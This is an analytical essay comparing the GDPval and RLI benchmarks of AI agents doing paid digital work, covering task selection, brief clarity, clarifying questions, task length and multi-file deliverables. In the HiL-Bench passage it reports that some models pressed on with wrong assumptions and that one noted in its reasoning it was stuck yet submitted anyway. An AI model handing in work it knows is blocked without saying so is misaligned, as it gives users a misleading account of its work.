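Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. Construction and transport were not among them.

Within each of the nine sectors, the researchers looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, though the final list has 44 occupations rather than 45. Total wages are the number of people in an occupation multiplied by their average pay, so a large, modestly paid occupation can rank above a small, well-paid one. For example, 500,000 clerks earning $45,000 each would receive $22.5 billion a year, while 50,000 specialists earning $250,000 each would receive $12.5 billion. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

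To decide which occupations counted as digital, Patwardhan and colleagues used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks people perform in each occupation. They had GPT-4o label every task as digital or not. They then weighted each task by the average of its ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, with each rating divided by its maximum. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total weight.

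Suppose a job consists of writing reports (weight 0.8), updating records (0.6) and inspecting buildings (0.6). The first two tasks are digital and make up 1.4 of the total weight of 2.0, or 70%, so the job qualifies. But GDPval has no physical tasks, so it leaves out the inspections. A high win-or-tie rate for an occupation therefore applies only to its digital tasks.

The task writers matched their tasks to O*NET's lists so that the tasks would be spread across each job. The gold subset covers 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific job tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. The second figure is probably more informative. Mazeika and colleagues considered O*NET for RLI and rejected it, partly because even its detailed activities include some as general as reading materials to decide what to do, which almost any office task would cover.

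Total wages determine which occupations are in GDPval, but not how much each one counts toward the overall score. Each occupation has five public tasks, even if its total wages are ten times another's. The overall score is therefore an average over tasks, and it doesn't measure the share of the occupations' $3 trillion in wages that AI could earn.

Patwardhan and colleagues also ruled out four kinds of digital work:

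- Work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, such as knowing which supplier always delivers late.
- Work that requires access to personal information, such as real patients' records.
- Work in proprietary software, such as a bank's own trading system.
- Work that consists of communicating with other people, such as negotiating a lease.

A model that works alone from a written brief would probably do worse on most of the tasks GDPval leaves out than on those it includes, so leaving them out probably raises scores.

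### RLI starts from a marketplace

Upwork sorts its freelance jobs into 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues used that list as their map of remote work. They then removed every category that did not suit a standardised test:

- Jobs that need contact with the client or a team, such as tutoring, customer service and project management.
- Physical work, such as local photography, and open-ended roles with no final deliverable.
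- Work on a client's live systems, such as testing a website for faults.
- Work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results.
- Software that evaluators could not inspect in a web browser, including back-end and desktop programs.
- Most legal work, because the documents contain personal information.
- Content writing, business writing and sales copy.

Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing and the related categories for a different reason. They judged that AI could already do many of these projects, so including them would reveal little. That is sensible for a test meant to track progress on work AI cannot yet do, but it means the automation rate doesn't measure the share of all remote work that AI can do, because the researchers removed some of the work that is easiest for AI in advance. They excluded only whole categories, so a consulting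 project that ended in a written report could stay.

The paper lists 43 eligible categories in its main text and 45 in an appendix, but the finished set covers only 23. Bookkeeping, civil engineering and information security were all eligible but have no projects in RLI. Mazeika and colleagues say that reviewing and cleaning the projects shifted the mix slightly, which seems an understatement, since about 20 eligible categories ended up empty.

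*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) gives the mix of job posts on Upwork, using the company's own data. The researchers work at OpenAI and Upwork. The table compares some of their figures with the shares that Mazeika and colleagues report for RLI.

| Category | Share of RLI projects | Share of Upwork job posts, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 13% | 10.0% |
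| 3D modelling and computer-aided design | 12% | 1.3% |
| Graphic design | 11% | 10.5% |
| Product design | 6% | 0.6% |
| Software testing | none | 8.7% |
| Digital marketing | none | 8.5% |
| Mobile app development | none | 7.8% |
| Content writing | none | 1.3% |

Video and graphic design have similar shares of the work in RLI and on Upwork, but 3D modelling is about nine times as common in RLI, possibly in part because the researchers posted one advert per category, however busy the category was. The three large categories with no RLI projects make up a quarter of Upwork's posts. Counting posts is also an imperfect way to measure the market, because a $50 logo counts as much as a $10,000 animation. 3D work might well have a larger share of spending than of posts.

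### How far the mix alone can move a score

Suppose writing jobs make up a share *s* of all projects. If an agent passes a fraction *w* of the writing jobs and a fraction *r* of everything else, its overall automation rate is:

*s* × *w* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

RLI's best score from October 2025 was 2.5%. Suppose a fifth of the projects had been writing jobs, and the agent had passed half of those and 2.5% of the rest. The writing jobs would have contributed 10 percentage points and the other projects 2, for a total of 12%. The score would have been almost five times as high without any improvement in the agent's abilities.

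The one-fifth share and the pass rate of one half are both invented. On Upwork, content writing and business writing together make up about 1.7% of posts, according to Chin and colleagues. With that share and the same pass rate, the 2.5% score would rise only to 3.3%. So if the aim was to represent freelance work as it is now, dropping these two categories probably did little to lower RLI's score. A share of one fifth is more plausible for remote work in general, which includes salaried staff who spend much of the week writing.

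AI may be part of the reason writing makes up a small share of the work on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Content writing also accounts for 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled. People who once paid freelancers for blog posts may now be producing them with ChatGPT. Video and animation work is much less common in ChatGPT conversations, and Upwork posts for it grew by about a third relative to Upwork posts overall.

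If this is happening, a freelance marketplace is poorly suited to measuring what AI can do, because clients stop posting the jobs that AI does well. A test that kept copying Upwork's current mix would get harder as AI improved. RLI partly avoids this because its set of projects is fixed and mostly past work. The evidence for the shift is only a correlation, however. Of the 63 categories Chin and colleagues compared, 43 fit the pattern, losing share where ChatGPT use was relatively high or gaining share where it was low.

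Most of RLI's other exclusions probably raise its score. Making a logo from a complete brief is easier than first having to find out what an indecisive client wants. If, again hypothetically, a quarter of the projects required such contact and the agent failed all of them, its score would fall from 2.5% to 1.9%. Excluding back-end and mobile software could instead lower the score, since the agents of 2025 were already fairly good at jobs that needed only code. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI that completed every RLI project might still do worse than people on the excluded work.

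The mix also matters less when an agent does about equally well on both kinds of work. RLI's best score from November 2026 was 41.3%. Adding the same hypothetical fifth of writing jobs, again with half of them passed, would raise it to only 43%.

### Software, writing and everything else

Mazeika and colleagues compared the two sets by having an AI model sort every RLI and GDPval brief into the categories of software engineering, research and writing, or other work. A brief belonged in one of the first two only if somebody with enough knowledge could do the job with those skills alone. Reading PDFs and writing a report counted as research and writing, but running simulations and then writing a report counted as other work, as did drawing a building or making an educational video.

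By this classification, GDPval consists mainly of software, research and writing, while RLI has far more of everything else. The boundaries are debatable. For instance, game development counted as software, although a client would also care about the artwork. But Brand and Burnham reached much the same view in their own review, finding that over half of GDPval's tasks rely on research. They attribute RLI's emphasis on multimedia to the rule that evaluators must be able to judge a deliverable by looking at or listening to it.

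Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that RLI is much closer than earlier benchmarks to the real freelance market, but their evidence for this is weaker. They estimated Upwork's mix of work by giving the AI model the names of the site's categories, without counting the jobs in each. Product design, with 0.6% of posts, therefore counted as much as software testing, with 8.7%. They acknowledge that a count of jobs would lean more towards software.

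The formula for writing jobs gives a rough idea of how much of the gap between GDPval and RLI the mix of work could explain. If agents passed half of the writing jobs, about 95% of the projects would have to be writing to raise the score from 2.5% to GDPval's 47.6%. GDPval has less writing than that, but not drastically less if research and other text-based office work are included. The mix could therefore explain a large part of the gap. The calculation can't show how large, because the pass rate for writing jobs is invented and GDPval's judges apply a different standard from RLI's. It also doesn't explain why the agents did so badly on the other work, much of which involves images, sound or 3D models.

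### What other benchmarks leave out

Both evaluations look broad beside most of the tests that AI developers use. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. Many of the tasks were near-duplicates, so they sampled 10,288 and used an AI model to match each one to the O*NET job families and work activities it involved. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and their agreement with each other and with the model was around 90%.

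Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks, although this job family employs only 7.6% of US workers. Other families received very little attention, even where most of the work is digital:

| Job family | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience, since test-makers favour work that is easy to specify and check. GDPval and RLI each fill part of the gap. GDPval includes legal tasks, which RLI almost entirely lacks. RLI includes building design and engineering models, and architecture alone makes up 7% of its projects.

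Wang and colleagues also scored each benchmark for coverage, meaning the share of O*NET's job families and work activities that its tasks touch at least once. GDPval covered 11 of the 23 job families (47.8%) and 58.5% of the activities, and no other benchmark covered more of either. RLI covered five job families (21.7%) and 17.1% of the activities. These figures do not show that RLI is narrow, because Wang and colleagues could map only nine of its projects; almost all the rest are private. Those nine projects still touched more job families than the 300 tasks sampled from SWE-bench, which touched three.

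Coverage is also easy to achieve, because a single task is enough for a whole job family to count as covered. Wang and colleagues found that the examples were heavily concentrated on two activities, getting information and working with computers. Dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job, was nearly absent. GDPval and RLI do little to fill this gap, because GDPval excludes communication between people and RLI excludes client contact and teamwork.

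## How completely the task is described

A popular explanation for GDPval's high scores is that its tasks are spelled out. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, an article on the 2025 results, reports that models seemed to succeed when they had the brief, the data and clear requirements, and to do less well in occupations that involve "reading between the lines" to understand what a client wants.

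"Spelled out" can mean three things, as the example of the bakery that orders a price list shows. The brief may be complete, giving the designer every fact the job requires, such as the cost of each loaf. The standard of success may be clear, so that the designer can tell what the owner will accept. The owner will refuse a page that looks amateurish, but "make it look professional" is harder to check than "set each price 30% above cost". The designer may also be able to ask questions, for example by phoning to find out whether the cafés want prices per dozen.

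GDPval and RLI both aim to give the AI a complete brief, and neither lets it ask questions. If GDPval's scores are higher because its tasks are clearer, the difference in clarity must lie mostly in the standard of success.

### How experts rated GDPval's briefs

The experts who graded GDPval's deliverables also rated 89% of the briefs in the gold subset as well specified, 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified (Patwardhan et al.). The figures for the full set are almost identical. "Well specified" meant that the instructions closely matched the clarity and detail people expect in real work. This is evidence against the popular explanation that GDPval's briefs spell out far more than a manager normally does. If they did, the experts should have rated many more of them as overspecified.

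However, a brief can be as clear as a normal request and still leave the AI with an easier job than an employee's. An employee who receives a two-line email may first have to find last month's report, whereas GDPval's reviewers made sure the AI already had whatever it needed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out the context often takes effort in real life. OpenAI also notes that a one-shot test misses work that improves over several drafts.

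To test how much the context helps, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote shorter versions of the briefs, averaging 42% of the original length. They removed directions to the relevant data in the input files, advice on how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. In the golf-club task, for example, they might have cut the sentence about which Word file contains the booking steps and which contains the screenshots. GPT-5 then did the tasks from the shorter briefs, and human experts graded the results.

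GDPval reports only that GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context. GPT-5's scores in this experiment are not comparable with its headline 38.8%, because the tasks came from an earlier version of the gold subset.

The experiment also removed several kinds of help at once, including details of the format, which make the standard of success clearer, and directions to the data, which save the model a search. The data itself stayed in the files, so the experiment mostly tested how well the model could find information, not how well it could work without it. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report giving professionals the same short briefs, and people might have done worse with them too.

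### RLI's briefs are complete too

Mazeika and colleagues kept a project only if it could be completed from the brief and input files alone. The freelancer who had done the job supplied both, and the researchers take this as assurance that nothing essential is missing. That is a little optimistic, because a freelancer may have learned something from the client in conversation and forgotten that it was never in the brief. But the researchers did ask freelancers for clarification when they needed it.

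Some freelancers' deliverables also had extra features that the brief did not request. In those cases, evaluators see a note in the viewer to ignore the extras, so that an agent does not lose for failing to guess them. Fewer than 20 projects have evaluator notes of any kind.

When Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and RLI in February 2026, the top scores were 74% and 4%. Both evaluations have complete briefs, so completeness cannot explain the 70-point difference. The third benchmark they reviewed, APEX-Agents, gives the AI banking, consulting and legal tasks along with many irrelevant files. Its top score was 30%, so even with irrelevant files, scores did not fall as low as on RLI.

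Some of RLI's briefs are more explicit than the golf-club one. In one that is more than twice as long, the client wants a web game called Mega Merge, in which players combine identical falling objects into higher-level ones. The game has to stay under 5 MB, run in four named browsers and display the score at the top of the screen. The client also specifies that the objects should bounce slightly when they land.

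The agents' failures also suggest that missing information was rarely the main problem. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators noted in roughly 400 evaluations, and a deliverable could have more than one:

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

A clearer task description would not have prevented some of the failures. Some agents delivered corrupted files. Others delivered eight-second videos when the client had requested eight minutes, or drew floor plans that did not match the sketches they had received. Poor quality is harder to interpret, because it can come from a lack of skill or a wrong guess about what the client would accept.

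### Standards that nobody writes down

Besides the file size and the browsers, the Mega Merge client asks for relaxing music and a "gratifying" sound when two objects combine. An agent can measure the file's size but has no simple way to check whether a sound is gratifying. Mazeika and colleagues mention web games that worked but had graphics below a professional standard. Such a game could fail even if it met every measurable requirement in its brief.

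The researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to score projects with detailed checklists. Design work in particular could satisfy every item and still fall short of a professional's work, so they had evaluators judge each deliverable as a whole instead.

GDPval has unwritten standards too. The golf club, for instance, wants its PDF to be "professionally branded". But such standards probably matter less for an office document than for a film or a 3D model. A plain-looking procedure is still useful if every step is in order and has the right screenshot beside it, whereas an animation with all the right objects may be worthless to a marketing department if they look crude.

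Writing these standards down would help only if the agents lacked this information. A professional illustrator does not need to be told that a drawing made of a few basic shapes will look childish. Some of the 2025 agents submitted drawings like that, probably because they could not draw any better or did not detect how the result looked, rather than because they lacked the information that clients dislike such drawings. If so, they failed for lack of ability, even though the standard was implicit.

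Tests of programming offer clearer examples of hidden standards. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems from a human-checked version of SWE-bench. In 18.8% of them, the automated tests required functions that the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug as described and still fail. Models that had seen the problems during training were more likely to pass, because they had information that the description left out. RLI's evaluators have more freedom than an automated test to accept a reasonable interpretation of the brief.

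### An RLI brief in GDPval's style

The client for the earbuds animations wants "high-quality" and "engaging" clips. They ask for five but list four features to show, without explaining what the extra clip is for. The brief gives no resolution and no length beyond "short".

The golf-club brief from Patwardhan and colleagues assigns the AI a role, explains who will use the document and describes what each input file is for. The earbuds brief might look like this in the same style:

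> You are a 3D animator at a consumer-electronics company that is launching earbuds with a replaceable battery. Your clips will be used on its product page. Create five MP4 clips, each 8 to 10 seconds, at 1920 × 1080 pixels. Show the silicone tips, the battery stem coming off and going back on, the charging case opening, the left and right markings, and the earbuds resting in the case. Use the front, back and top pictures for the shape of the earbuds, and the other two for the battery and the case. The earbuds must keep the same shape and color in every clip, and no part may pass through another. Also supply the 3D models of the earbuds and case as FBX files. The clips should look professional and suit an online shop.

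The role, the length, the resolution and the subject of the fifth clip are invented, and they settle questions that the original leaves to the animator. The rule about shape and color also turns part of "high-quality" into something an agent can check. An agent that could make good clips but would have misjudged their length might now succeed.

The last sentence still depends on a shared idea of what looks professional, just as the golf club's brief does. The rewrite also leaves the hardest part of the job unchanged: building a convincing pair of earbuds from a few pictures and animating them. An agent that can't do this would probably fail with either brief. Running all of RLI with both kinds of brief would show how many failures come from unclear standards.

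### When agents can ask

Both evaluations exclude work that depends on contact with clients, so neither shows whether an AI notices that it needs more information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for Scale AI in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They started with 300 tasks that leading models could usually complete, half in software engineering and half involving database queries. Annotators then removed or muddled three to five essential pieces of information in each task.

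One database task requires a count of "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit for a quick one. Another calls for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. Each gap has a single correct answer that the agent cannot find in the files or realistically guess. Earlier tests of whether agents ask clarifying questions, such as QuestBench and UserBench, mostly used gaps that were visible from the start, and usually no more than one per task.

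The agent can send questions to a simulated human, which is another AI model with access to the missing details. The simulated human gives an answer only if a question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without this help. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for the missing details.

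| Model | Database, all information | Database, had to ask | Software, all information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models had the technical skill for most of these tasks but failed to get the information they needed. The GPT models rarely asked for it and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more about the databases, but its questions were often too broad. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

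Asking every question at the start would not have solved the problem. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became apparent only after work began. A freelancer can likewise discover halfway through a job that two of the client's measurements conflict.

An agent could also find every gap by asking about everything, which would waste the client's time. The benchmark therefore has a second score, Ask-F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that target a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps the agent resolves):

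Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them, its recall is 80%. If it asks 50 questions to do so and only four are relevant, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the database tasks, 57.5%, but scored only 29.9% on the software tasks.

Agents' weakness at asking questions comes partly from how developers set them up. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents in the software their developers provide, where some settings discourage questions once work has started. Strong instructions to ask questions and a new tool for asking them raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%. Similar changes raised the rate for Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%.

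Training can help too. In the original study, Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant ones. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training only on databases also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, so the model had probably learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague.

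Scores have risen a lot since the spring. By early December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These are probably success rates across both kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 24% in the original results but is listed at 38.3% on the leaderboard, so part of the rise may come from changes to the test.

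With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80% across the two kinds of task in the spring. Muse Wonder now does about as well when it has to ask for what is missing. This comparison may understate how much having to ask still lowers scores, because newer models would probably also do better with full information.

HiL-Bench doesn't show how often real briefs have gaps like these, because annotators deliberately added them. Its simulated human also always has an exact answer, whereas a real client may not know what counts as a quick pit stop.

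RLI's instructions forbid questions, so the rise in RLI scores cannot be directly explained by agents getting better at asking them. Such improvement could still make agents more useful to real clients, but neither RLI nor GDPval would detect it. On a real job with an incomplete brief, an agent that asks good questions might succeed where an equally skilled agent would fail by guessing.

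## How long the work takes

A typical RLI project takes a person more than twice as long as a typical GDPval task. If every extra hour gives an AI another chance to go wrong, length could explain part of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%.

| | GDPval gold subset | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Mean | 9.5 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Longest | 100 hours | 450 hours |

A few very long jobs pull both means far above the medians. RLI's long projects are normal for its market. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar average length across 275 finished Upwork jobs by 60 freelancers.

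Most of these hours are self-reported rather than timed. RLI's freelancers often gave round numbers, and when one gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint. The researchers have no completion time for 16% of the projects. Patwardhan and colleagues give two means for the same 220 tasks. Their table of task statistics gives 9.5 hours, while their cost analysis uses 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, which fits the "7 hours" in their introduction.

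### Time horizons

Researchers often describe an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task the model is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR measures length by the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

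To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task, plots success against human time and fits a falling curve. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A 50% chance of success is too low for most paid work. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than those at 50%, so an agent with a five-hour horizon at 50% could manage only about an hour's work at 80%.

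The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and many RLI projects take longer than that.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a simple explanation of why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two days' work. Suppose a long task is a chain of smaller ones that must all succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work then has only a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

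In this model, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord found that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer number to estimate. A good fit would suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

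If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of five-hour tasks, its success rate on tasks of *t* hours should be:

*p*^(*t*/5)

The best score in GDPval's first round was 47.6%, and the median GDPval task takes five hours. For RLI's median of 11.5 hours, the formula gives 0.476^2.3, or about 18%. The answer depends a good deal on which lengths go into it:

| Failure rate | Lengths compared | Predicted success on RLI |
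|---|---|---|
| Constant | Medians | 18% |
| Constant | Means (9.5 and 28.9 hours) | 10% |
| Constant | Means, using 404 minutes for GDPval | 4% |
| Constant | Full range of lengths in both | 29% |
| Falling as the task goes on | Medians | 29% |

The rows that use means come closest to the real 2.5%, but they are the least trustworthy. A 450-hour project raises RLI's mean a lot but counts as only one success or failure. A better method is to calculate the chance of success at every length and then average the results. The fourth row does this, assuming that the lengths in both sets are log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Mazeika and colleagues found this to be roughly true of RLI. Many RLI projects are short, and the agent should complete a good share of those, so the prediction rises to 29%, whichever mean is right for GDPval.

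The last row uses a later estimate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task:

success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the scale, and *k* determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI models clustered around 0.6. At that value, models would succeed at long tasks more often than a constant rate implies, so length would explain even less of the gap.

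The 47.6% and the 2.5% also come from different agents, Claude Opus 4.1 and Manus. GPT-5 was tested on both GDPval and RLI. It scored 38.8% on GDPval, which the constant rate and the two medians translate to a predicted 11% on RLI, but it scored 1.7% there. The prediction is much further off for GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on RLI, against a predicted score of about 69%.

All of these figures treat GDPval's win-or-tie rate as the chance of completing a task without a fatal error. The two are different because a sound deliverable can lose to a better one, so the rate need not be close to 100% even on a ten-minute task. The calculation can show roughly how much extra length might lower the rate, but differences of a few points between rows are not meaningful.

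### Does the failure rate really fall?

A failure rate that falls as a task goes on could mean that agents become more reliable once they are past the start, but mixing easy and hard tasks could produce the same fall even if they don't.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of one kind of task and a 50% chance in each hour of another, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Its average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks, 36% on four-hour tasks and 22% on eight-hour tasks. Between four and eight hours, the average falls by only about 12% per hour, because almost all the remaining successes come from the easier kind of task. The hourly chance of failure hasn't changed for either kind.

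Ord noted this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general, because a curve of success against task length, however accurately measured, cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If two attempts usually end the same way, much of the variation comes from differences between tasks and little from luck during an attempt.

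Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results counted against both a steady and a falling rate, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times.

In METR's description, GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Its horizon, the task length at which it would be expected to succeed about half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided most of those outcomes.

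### What happens on longer work

GDPval's results fit the idea that longer tasks are harder. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the AI's win rate is highest on tasks of up to two hours and declines steadily after that. But fewer than 55 of the 220 tasks are that short, and the longer tasks may also come from different occupations than the short ones.

On RLI, by contrast, the newest models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety found this in July 2026 when it grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers. The models could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which are quick jobs for a skilled person, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. The Center concluded that time horizons do not suit RLI and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

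This is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate across all of RLI. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects. With a constant rate and RLI's spread of lengths, almost all of those successes should have been on projects shorter than the 11.5-hour median. A flat line means about half were on longer projects. A gentle decline could still have gone undetected, because Fable 5 had only 38 successes across the groups.

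If length makes so little difference within RLI, a version with only five-hour projects would have produced similar scores. This is stronger evidence against length as the explanation for the gap than any prediction from half-lives. But it comes only from 2026 models, because the 2025 agents completed at most six projects each, too few to show a pattern.

The largest study of task length and success, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), falls between these results. It compares two ways AI might take over work. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on short and long tasks together.

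Researchers at MIT FutureTech started with written tasks from the O*NET database. They had GPT-5 turn each one into short scenarios containing all the necessary information, and 41 language models wrote answers. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person, and their median estimate was 2.5 hours.

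In the March 2026 version, with 17,205 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7. The success rate was only about 7.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. By July, Mertens and colleagues had more than 60,000 ratings, and the drop was 6.6 points. The decline was clear in about half of the job families and undetectable in the others. Newer models outperformed older ones by roughly the same amount at every task length, which is consistent with a rising tide.

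Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to METR's software tasks and found a slope more than three times as steep as in their own March data. A tenfold increase in task length would lower a 60% success rate to about 34% on METR's tasks, compared with 52% in the March data.

### Within one kind of work and across many

These findings can all be right if how long a job takes predicts its difficulty within one kind of work but not across kinds. A long animation job is probably harder for an AI than a short one, but a short animation job may still be much harder than a long data-entry job.

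An invented agent shows how a decline within each kind of work can vanish in the total. It does two kinds of project, coding and music transcription:

| | 2-hour projects | 20-hour projects |
|---|---|---|
| Success on coding | 80% | 40% |
| Success on transcription | 10% | 5% |
| Share of projects that are coding | 25% | 75% |
| Overall success | 27.5% | 31.3% |

Longer projects halve the agent's chances in both kinds of work. The overall rate still rises, because more of the long projects are coding.

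When METR compared existing benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning problems. An agent that can manage an hour of programming might manage only about a minute of clicking through menus. Poor tools may be one reason, since OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined on that computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks.

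The link between length and difficulty also varied. It was strong for competitive programming and weak for questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer's freelance coding jobs, METR found no significant link between a job's price and the success of OpenAI's o1. Price only approximates effort, but the result is notable because all the jobs are in the same trade.

RLI mixes animation, music, architecture and data work, so a flat line across project lengths is unsurprising. GDPval covers more occupations, but most of its tasks are office research and writing, which may be similar enough for length to matter. Breaking RLI's results down by category would test this explanation, although its 23 categories average only about ten projects each.

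Unreliable times could also flatten the line. If a freelancer remembers a six-hour job as 15 hours, an easy project ends up among the long ones. RLI and the MIT study both rely on reported times, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks, which may explain part of the difference between their slopes.

### Hours and parts

Ord attributes agents' lower success rate on longer jobs to the number of parts that must all go right. The hours a job takes are only a rough measure of that number. If a job has *n* independent parts and the agent gets each one right with probability *q*, it gets the whole job right with probability *q*^*n*.

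One RLI client wants designs for an apartment and supplies a scanned floor plan, site photos and some measurements. The brief calls for three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views and a sheet of materials. It also calls for six furniture layouts, a redrawn floor plan and separate plans for the lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and toilet installation. With the 3D source files, that is more than 25 files. If an agent got each of 25 files right 95% of the time, it would get all of them right only 28% of the time. At 99% per file, it would get all of them right 78% of the time.

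The parts of a real project are not independent. If the agent puts the bathroom door in the wrong place in its 3D model, every view of that design will be wrong, and if the model is right, the views will probably all be usable. The 28% is therefore probably too low for an agent with this accuracy. But a project like this still has many more ways to fail than a single illustration that took an artist just as many hours, because an image generator can produce the illustration in one step.

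METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task, because the problems could be divided among 1,000 people. That makes sense for measuring whether an agent can sustain a long piece of reasoning. But for a client who has ordered 1,000 correct answers, the risk of an error still builds up with each problem, whether one agent does the work or a thousand do.

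Mertens and colleagues build the distinction into a formula. The number of steps that must all succeed, *N*, depends on the task's length, *T*:

*N* = *N*₀ × *T*^*γ*

If *γ* is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. If *γ* is 0.2, it has only about 1.6 times as many, and success should fall much more slowly with length. The value of *γ* can differ between kinds of work, which would explain why success declines with length in some job families but not in others.

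Their own study probably has a low *γ* because its design limited answers to 700 words. One of its week-long tasks is planning a nine-month training programme for future supervisors at a manufacturer. A person might spend most of that week on drafts and details, but the AI has to produce only a page or two. The training programme and a half-hour tutoring plan therefore need answers of about the same length, even though the training programme takes a person far longer to prepare.

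RLI projects require the finished files. Two of the common faults in 2025 were missing pieces and files that contradicted each other, which are typical of jobs with many parts. Benchmarks that take an agent through several stages of a project test for this weakness more directly. But the most common fault on RLI was poor quality, which can ruin even a single-part project such as a logo.

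## Files, images, sound and 3D models

When a client orders an email, the model's reply is the deliverable, and the model can reread every word before it finishes. To deliver a logo or an animation, an agent has to build a file with other software, then open it to see how it looks.

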